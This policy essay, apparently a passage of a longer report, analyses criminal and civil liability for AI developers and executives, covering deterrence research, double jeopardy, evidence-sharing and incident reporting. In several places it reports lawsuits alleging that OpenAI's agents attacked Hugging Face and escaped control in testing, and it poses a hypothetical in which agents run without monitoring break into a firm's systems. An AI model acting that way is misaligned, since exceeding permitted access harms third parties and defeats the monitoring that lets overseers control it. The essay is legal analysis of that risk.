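The case is less encouraging as evidence of deterrence. The company paid about $600 million in fines, restitution and other sanctions, against almost $3 billion in OxyContin revenue during the period of false marketing. If the false claims produced more than a fifth of that revenue, they brought in more than the company paid in sanctions, before counting its costs. Convicting three of the most senior people at the business also did not keep it within the law. In 2020 an affiliated company, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to three more felonies, for conduct that began in 2007.

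### Could the government exclude an AI executive?

No equivalent rule exists for AI. Under the ordinary procurement rules, an agency can bar a contractor, or a person who works for one, from federal contracts. The grounds include a conviction for fraud or another offence that shows a lack of business honesty. Releasing a model a day before its report arrived would not obviously be dishonest, so an executive could contest a ban based on the misdemeanour alone. A ban normally lasts no more than three years. In *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012), the law firm Holland & Knight stresses how much discretion agencies have over the length.

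A ban would also harm AI executives less than it harmed the Purdue executives. Federal programmes pay for a large share of American medicines, and few drug companies could employ someone who put those payments at risk. AI companies have many private customers. But health officials have favoured excluding executives partly because excluding a whole company could leave patients without its drugs. An agency that relied on a company's models would have a similar reason to ban an officer and keep buying from the company.

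The other consequences would be milder still. AI executives don't need a professional licence for their jobs, so only those who happen to hold one, such as lawyers, could lose it. A company can lose the usual exemption for private share sales if one of its officers has a recent conviction connected with selling securities or making false filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a conviction for releasing an unaudited model wouldn't count. A listed company would ordinarily have to tell investors about an officer's conviction, which would be embarrassing but would not stop it raising money.

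Congress could add an exclusion period for convicted executives to the AI statute, but a long one would weaken the case for strict liability, just as a long court-imposed ban would.

### What research has found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the first systematic review of the subject, written for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews evidence on social policy. The researchers searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies. Some were laboratory experiments or surveys in which managers responded to imaginary situations, while others compared official records of punishments and violations.

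The table shows the average correlations from studies that measured punishment and offending at one point in time. Zero means no relationship, and a positive figure means that the punishment measure was associated with less offending.

| Measure | Whose offending | Results combined | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
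| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone had no statistically significant effect on either individuals or companies. Combining several kinds of measure had a small but significant effect on both. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in offending. Of the 25 averages that Simpson and colleagues calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were significant.

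Even these results may overstate deterrence. Studies that did not control for other influences tended to find stronger effects, which suggests that those influences were partly responsible. Simpson and colleagues mention one possibility, that companies fear damage to their reputation more than the punishment itself. Experiments also found weaker effects than other designs where the data allowed a comparison.

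The review is a particular problem for people who want to prosecute executives, because it doesn't show that personal liability works better than corporate liability and some of its results suggest the opposite. When Simpson and colleagues analysed the types of offence separately, heavier punishment was associated with less financial and environmental crime by companies, but more financial crime by individuals. They suggested that punishing companies might work better than punishing individuals for financial offences. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the statistical method used for them makes chance differences more likely to look significant.

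It also contains little about the nearest equivalents to an AI offence. Only about 7% of the results came from workplace safety, and less than 1% from consumer safety, which includes food and drugs. Almost half came from environmental crimes and another 30% from financial crimes. None of the averages separates strict-liability offences from the rest.

CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on a US Justice Department site, rates deterrence strategies "Ineffective" based on the review, but the evidence doesn't justify so firm a rating. The rating covers individuals as well as companies, although the site's reviewers analysed only company results. For regulatory policy, they relied on the 18 results in the table, but Simpson and colleagues also had eight from studies that compared groups of companies, and those showed a significant deterrent effect. The interval for punishing companies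 runs from slightly harmful to more effective than the best average in the table, so nobody knows whether punishing them deters crime.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) later analysed 80 results from 58 studies and again found that combined measures deterred best. Most of the team had worked on the first review, so this is not independent confirmation. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) set out plans for an update.

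Research on ordinary crime has generally found that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a longer sentence does. In the simple model, only the average punishment matters, so a 40% chance of six months in jail deters as much as a 20% chance of a year, because both average 2.4 months. If executives are like other people, the 40% chance of six months would deter them more, so Congress should focus on getting cases to court and keep the maximum sentence low. Simpson and colleagues' review includes one direct test of the simple model, in which John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that it poorly predicted compliance by the heads of Australian nursing homes.

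### Would officers ask more questions?

Supporters say that executives take more care when they are personally at risk. An opinion piece in Common Dreams compares releasing AI without safeguards to drunk driving, which the law punishes because it is dangerous, even if nobody crashes. It argues that AI leaders risk other people's lives for money, and would take fewer risks if they could lose their fortunes and "spend much of the rest of their lives in prison". The threat of such penalties might well change their behaviour, but a misdemeanour can't carry them. Slabe also hopes to change how the industry treats risk, not to increase prosecutions. The Australian workplace manslaughter offences he helped to introduce carry up to 25 years in prison for officers, and require proof of negligence.

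A better argument for the misdemeanour is that most violations would probably come from carelessness, which takes little effort to avoid. The founder in the earlier example gives up $50 million by waiting for the report, but an officer who forgets to ask whether it has arrived saves perhaps $1,000 worth of his time. With the same $8 million cost of conviction, his break-even chance of conviction is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, so even a rarely used law should persuade him to ask.

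The officer's question would affect other people too. If he won't sign without seeing the report, the team that wants to launch has to get one, and the engineer who knows it is late has a reason to say so. This is how the rule in *Park* is supposed to work. The argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives, and the Campbell review does not measure what officers ask before a launch.

Boards might react as well. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, argues that a company's legal risks affect its directors' legal duties, because a successful lawsuit over AI can be a warning that they must not ignore. A conviction would be at least as clear a warning. However, Petrin is writing about civil law, and prefers holding the organisation responsible to holding individuals responsible or using strict liability.

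Supporters can also argue that civil damages don't deter enough. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company can't pay more than it owns, so lawsuits can't make it take proper care against a harm that would exceed its assets. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it would spend far too little on prevention. A penalty that applies before any harm occurs avoids this problem, but it doesn't have to be criminal. The paper recommends regulation, with criminal penalties for egregious cases.

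### Scapegoats, caution and relocation

The difference between the hired officer and the founder also supports one of the critics' main predictions, that junior people would take the blame. A founder might name a head of compliance with a modest salary and no shares, who would risk jail while the people who set the launch date kept the profits.

Experience so far is mixed. The people jailed for the workplace-death offence owned their businesses, but the businesses were small. At Purdue, prosecutors charged top managers, not compliance staff, but did not charge any of the Sackler family, who owned the company. The most likely scapegoat at a large AI company may therefore be a well-paid executive just below the people with the most to gain. Requiring the named officer to have the power to stop a launch would help, but only if the officer could use that power without losing their job.

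Critics also expect the offence to make officers too cautious. Suppose an officer would get a $200,000 bonus for launching a model and lose $8 million if convicted. If he sees a 3% chance that the report is defective, his expected loss is $240,000, so he will block the launch. The company would lose $40 million in profit, and the public would lose a month's use of a model that was probably safe. Delaware's generous reimbursement rules exist to prevent this kind of caution. Potter Anderson quotes a court's view that capable people should be able to serve as directors without fear of having to pay to defend their integrity.

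Overcaution is a real danger, but its extent depends on how the offence is written. The officer is cautious because he can't tell whether the evaluator's report is valid. If he can confirm in a public register that the evaluator has filed a satisfactory report for that version, his risk of conviction falls almost to zero and he has no reason to hold the model back. Under a vague standard such as "adequate safeguards", he could never be sure he had complied, and overcaution would be a serious problem.

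The objection that companies would relocate is weaker. If the law covers foreign developers, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would also have to give up its American customers to escape liability. Even a 30% chance of a $20 million fine has an expected cost of only $6 million, too little to justify moving thousands of employees. Companies are more likely to move risky internal tests to a foreign data centre, which would be cheaper and easier to hide. There is little evidence for either prediction because no AI company has faced an offence like this.

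### Leaders who already accept the risk

Ordinary penalties might not deter some AI leaders. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they went on building more powerful models. The threat of six months in jail is unlikely to stop someone who keeps doing work that he thinks might kill him.

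This argument is too simple. A small chance of a distant catastrophe, shared with everyone else, affects people differently from a personal appearance in court next year. A leader may also believe that his company makes catastrophe less likely by carrying on, because it is more careful than its rivals, but he could still want to avoid a criminal record.

Fear of losing a race is harder to overcome. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' incentives to be careful. Two laboratories might both prefer to wait a month for their audits, but launch early because each expects the other to. If each believed that the law would force the other to wait, neither would need to rush. The offence could therefore help leaders who want to be careful but fear falling behind. However, they would have to believe that prosecutors would act against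 a rival, and the record of the workplace-death offence gives them little reason to. A domestic law also would not restrain a foreign rival that has no American customers.

That leaves the leader who is convinced that his company must win, either for money or because he thinks the world will be safer if it does. In the table, his break-even chance was 625%, and doubling the maximum sentence would not bring it below 100%. But he can't release a model without the named officer's approval and the work of engineers who have less to gain than he does. If he can dismiss an officer who refuses to approve an unaudited launch, he will soon find one who agrees. Protecting that officer from dismissal would probably do more to stop him than adding six months to the sentence.

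## How would prosecution fit with civil enforcement?

A developer that broke the proposed law could face prosecution, regulatory action and private lawsuits over the same breach. The Constitution permits this, so the problems are mainly practical. Lawyers in each case will want evidence from the others, and companies may stop reporting incidents if prosecutors can use the reports to convict them. Civil penalties can also be far larger than a misdemeanour fine, so supporters of prosecution have to explain what it would add.

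### Who can already take a developer to court?

State AI laws rely on civil penalties. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. Injured people cannot sue under the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws. In S.B. 315, Illinois set the same maximum penalties as New York. Officials can also use general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, which have no compute threshold.

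| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California Unfair Competition Law | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | State attorney general and local prosecutors | $10,000 per violation in the claim against OpenAI |
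| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually nothing for a first violation, then over $50,000 for each breach of an order |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A low limit per violation can still produce a large total. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations,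 the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them.

But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and a court could count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta is asking the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

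The FTC is also investigating, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages, and the agency intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The most likely result is an order governing future conduct, because the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first violation.

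Florida is already running civil and criminal cases side by side. Its attorney general said in April that his criminal investigation of OpenAI would proceed alongside a civil one that his office had opened earlier that month (Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026)). The civil lawsuit that followed has ten counts (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Anyone who answers questions in that lawsuit has to consider how prosecutors in the same office might use the answers.

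Private plaintiffs can also sue developers. In *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a bereaved relative is suing OpenAI and Altman for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make such claims easier by imposing strict civil liability on developers.

### Can the government punish a company twice?

The Fifth Amendment protects people and companies from a second criminal punishment for the same offence, but it does not stop the government from also seeking a civil penalty. The government's ability to pursue both therefore depends largely on whether a court accepts that the penalty is civil.

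In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge three Oklahoma bankers over loans for which they had already been penalised, because the earlier penalties were civil. A federal banking regulator had accused the bankers of arranging improper loans, and they had agreed to pay between $12,500 and $16,500 each and to stay out of banking unless the regulator let them return. To decide whether a penalty is civil, a court starts with the label that Congress chose. If Congress called it civil, the defendant needs "the clearest proof" that it is so punitive that it amounts to a criminal penalty.

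Courts consider several factors when deciding whether a penalty is civil or criminal, including whether it resembles a traditional punishment, whether it is excessive for its purposes other than punishment, and whether it applies only to people with a guilty state of mind. A civil penalty that requires no proof of fault is therefore easier to defend as civil. Congress could safely combine the misdemeanour with a daily civil penalty for the same missing audit. An acquittal would not prevent the civil case, because the government has less to prove in it.

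Two criminal cases are harder to combine. In *Brown v. Ohio* (1977), a man who had pleaded guilty to joyriding could not then be tried for stealing the same car, because joyriding was a lesser included offence. Similarly, if an AI company pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour in March and prosecutors found emails in September proving that it knew the audit was missing, they probably could not charge the felony. There may be an exception for facts that prosecutors could not have discovered earlier with reasonable effort, but they should look for evidence of knowledge before accepting a plea.

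A state can still bring its own prosecution. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), Alabama had convicted Terance Gamble of possessing a gun after a felony conviction, and federal prosecutors charged him over the same gun. The Supreme Court upheld the federal prosecution 7–2 because the state and federal governments are separate sovereigns, so their laws create separate offences. California and New York give defendants more protection through statutes that limit a second prosecution after another government has tried the same conduct. Justice Department policy is generally not to follow a state prosecution with a federal one unless the state case left a substantial federal interest unprotected.

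Civil penalties also raise the question of when a jury is required. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not use an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. He had a right to a jury because the claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit. The Court distinguished a 1977 decision that let OSHA penalise employers without a jury, because those employers had broken new kinds of safety rules.

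A penalty for a missing audit looks more like the OSHA case, and a penalty for lying to an evaluator looks more like fraud. A cautious drafter would require the Commerce Department to sue in federal court for both penalties, although this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes civil enforcement attractive. State agencies are less constrained, because this part of the Constitution applies only to the federal government.

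Congress could also make officials choose between a civil penalty and prosecution, since one penalty is enough for an honest mistake about an audit. The food and drug statute does this for some adulterated food. Britain's Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 is broader. It lets an authorised regulator impose a financial penalty for certain offences instead of prosecuting, and a company that receives one cannot then be convicted of the same offence.

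### One breach and three cases

Suppose a federal rule requires monitoring whenever a frontier model can use tools. On 1 March a developer runs a test with the monitoring off, and its AI agents break into a software firm's systems and cause $15 million in damage. The Commerce Department opens a civil investigation in April and refers the case to the Justice Department in June. The firm sues for damages in July.

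The developer must keep its records from the start. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve all related material, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama, one of those states, issued a subpoena later in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Destroying logs to obstruct a federal investigation would be a felony, far more serious than the original misdemeanour.

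In April the Commerce Department demands the logs and written answers about who approved the test. The developer cannot refuse by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because companies have no such right. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the FDA sent a health food company written questions in a civil case, then warned it that a prosecution might follow. A vice president answered them, and his answers gave prosecutors at least some useful evidence or leads. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the food and drug statute. He could have invoked his own right against self-incrimination, and the company could have appointed someone else who could answer without incriminating themselves.

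The Commerce Department can therefore pass the developer's answers to prosecutors in June, unless Congress has restricted their use. But the Court in *Kordel* warned that the result might differ if the government had brought a civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, or had concealed its plans. In 2005 a judge threw out perjury charges against Richard Scrushy, the former head of HealthSouth, because prosecutors had secretly influenced how the SEC questioned him. Officials don't always have to announce a criminal investigation, but they must not mislead a witness about it.

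Prosecutors are less free to share evidence with civil lawyers than civil lawyers are to share it with them. If prosecutors use a grand jury, a secret panel that can demand documents and testimony, they generally need a court order to share what it hears with civil lawyers. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this limit even to civil lawyers inside the Justice Department. Prosecutors can charge a misdemeanour without a grand jury, so the problem may never arise in a simple case. In a case that might become a felony, the civil team should collect the logs itself before the grand jury starts.

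In September the software firm's lawyers question the officer whom the developer had named as responsible for internal tests. Strict liability makes even ordinary questions dangerous for her, because if she agrees that she had the power to stop the test, she has supplied a large part of the criminal case against her, whatever she knew about the monitoring. She can refuse to answer, and a criminal jury must not hold that against her, but a civil jury may. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), a case about prison discipline, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Constitution does not forbid holding silence against someone in a civil case when there is other evidence against them. Some courts also let a jury hold an officer's silence against her employer.

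She could ask the judge to stay, or pause, the lawsuit until the criminal case ends. Judges consider how much the two cases overlap, how much a delay would hurt the plaintiff and what the public needs. They are much more willing to grant a stay after prosecutors have filed charges than during an investigation. A misdemeanour trial about whether the monitoring was on might take only days, so the software firm would lose less by waiting than it would in a long fraud case.

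In December the developer pleads guilty. The software firm can use the plea as an admission that the monitoring was off, but it must still prove that monitoring would have prevented the damage. A plaintiff would need the kind of evidence found in OpenAI's belief that its current monitoring would have given warning of the Hugging Face breach.

A conviction after trial would help the firm less. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can ordinarily use a conviction to prove the underlying facts only if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison. Judges can also prevent a defendant from disputing a fact that a criminal court has already decided, but they are more reluctant to do so after a minor offence, because the defendant may not have thought the charge worth fighting. If the judge let the developer plead "no contest", which means accepting punishment without admitting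 guilt, the firm could not use the plea against the developer.

The final question is how much the developer pays in total. Suppose it faces a $20 million criminal fine, a $10 million federal civil penalty and a $1 million state penalty, as well as the $15 million claim for damages. Under Justice Department policy since 2018, its lawyers should consider what a company is paying other authorities for the same misconduct. They might reduce the criminal fine to $10 million because of the federal civil penalty, cutting total penalties from $31 million to $21 million. They would have less reason to reduce the fine because of the damages, which are compensation. Under the policy, prosecutors should also not use the threat of charges merely to extract a larger civil settlement. But the policy does not bind the states, and a company cannot enforce it in court.

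### What if a company reports itself?

Under New York's law, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The state office that receives the report does not release it in response to public records requests, but it must consider sending it to the attorney general, who can sue. The reporting rules do not stop the attorney general from using a report against the developer that wrote it. If Congress created a strict-liability crime with a similar reporting rule, one honest report could contain nearly everything a prosecutor needed.

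Lawsuits based on voluntary disclosures may make companies more guarded. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relied partly on incidents that the company had disclosed voluntarily, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But officials evidently can't rely on companies' goodwill. OpenAI gave Bonta's office a figure of more than 80 incidents, which was higher than any it had published. Bonta says the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

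An example shows how much the treatment of reports matters. Suppose a developer discovers that it ran an internal test without monitoring. There is a one-in-five chance that officials will find out on their own. If they do, and can use what they learn, the company will be convicted and fined $20 million. Staying silent therefore costs $4 million on average, plus a fifth of any penalty for failing to report.

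| How the law treats the report | Average cost of reporting | Penalty for silence needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $20 million | More than $80 million |
| Half the usual fine | $10 million | More than $30 million |
| Prosecutors cannot use the report or any leads from it | $4 million | Any amount |

New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first failure to report would add only $200,000 to the average cost of not reporting. Without protection for reports, a company that cared only about money would not report. Real companies also worry about leaks, and sometimes a victim notices the breach first, as Hugging Face did. Companies are most tempted to hide a breach when it has hurt nobody outside the company.

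A promise not to use the report itself would be weaker than the protection in the table's last row, because investigators could still read the report and then demand the logs it mentioned. A ban on using leads from the report would prevent this, but it can put convictions at risk. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses' evidence was unaffected by his protected testimony to Congress. The office that received AI incident reports would therefore have to keep them from prosecutors, who could then show in any later case that their evidence came from elsewhere.

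Existing protections for incident reports are useful models for an AI statute, though none fits exactly. A pilot who reports an inadvertent mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The regulator also may not use the report for enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. An AI statute that copied the exception for crimes would leave most reports unprotected, because under strict liability almost every breach would be a crime. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is a better model because it keeps companies' mandatory incident reports out of court but leaves their ordinary records available as evidence.

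Congress should give full protection against the misdemeanour to a developer that reports an internal breach on time and stops the test. The protection should also cover the officer who signs the report, who might otherwise claim her own right to silence and refuse to sign. A reduced civil penalty could still apply, so that developers would still have a reason to test carefully. False reports should get no protection, and neither should an unaudited public launch, which officials can see for themselves.

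### Would civil penalties be enough on their own?

The usual argument for civil enforcement is that the standard of proof is lower. That would make little difference for this offence, because a prosecutor could use the public register to prove that the evaluator's report was missing. The lower standard would matter much more if the offence depended on whether a model was "unreasonably" dangerous.

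Civil enforcement has a clearer advantage in setting the size of the penalty. Under *Southern Union*, prosecutors who wanted a criminal fine of twice a company's gain would have to prove the gain to a jury. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a case about civil penalties for water pollution, the Supreme Court gave defendants the right to a jury on whether they broke the law but let the judge decide how much they should pay. So a judge could set a large civil penalty without the second trial that prosecutors abandoned in the PG&E case. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines would still limit a civil penalty meant as punishment.

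Civil courts can also act sooner. A regulator can ask for a temporary order while the case is under way, whereas a criminal court generally has to wait for a conviction to punish the company. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and by late September was seeking to restrain its development work. Because frontier models go out of date quickly, an early order could matter more than the final penalty.

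The legal scholar V. S. Khanna argued in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (1996) that suitably designed civil liability could usually deter companies as effectively as prosecution does, and at lower cost. His argument is persuasive for companies, which cannot go to jail, but whether it holds for their officers depends on how likely they are to be caught.

The hired officer in the earlier example has a $200,000 bonus at stake, and a conviction would cost him $8 million on average. If Congress replaced the crime with a $1 million civil fine that his employer could not pay for him, he would still wait for the report before a public launch, because a 30% chance of punishment would make the fine cost him $300,000 on average. But if an unlawful internal test offered the same bonus with a 6% chance of punishment, the fine would cost him only $60,000 on average and he would go ahead. At the same odds,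 the threat of conviction would cost him $480,000 on average, more than the bonus. Congress could raise the civil fine to $4 million, but many officers could not pay it, whereas jail can deter people whose savings are too small for a fine to deter them.

Prosecution also gives investigators stronger powers to gather evidence. Civil investigators mostly have to ask a company for its records, then go to court if the answers are inadequate, as California says OpenAI's were. If there is probable cause to believe a crime was committed, a judge can authorise agents to search the company's offices and copy its servers without warning. Such searches would be most useful for investigating internal tests, where the company holds nearly all the evidence.

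Strict liability would make a search warrant easier to get, because agents would not need evidence of what the company's leaders knew. An honest mistake, such as a missing log, might be enough to justify searching the company's most sensitive systems. Congress could require agents to subpoena the records first, unless they could show a judge that the company was likely to destroy them.
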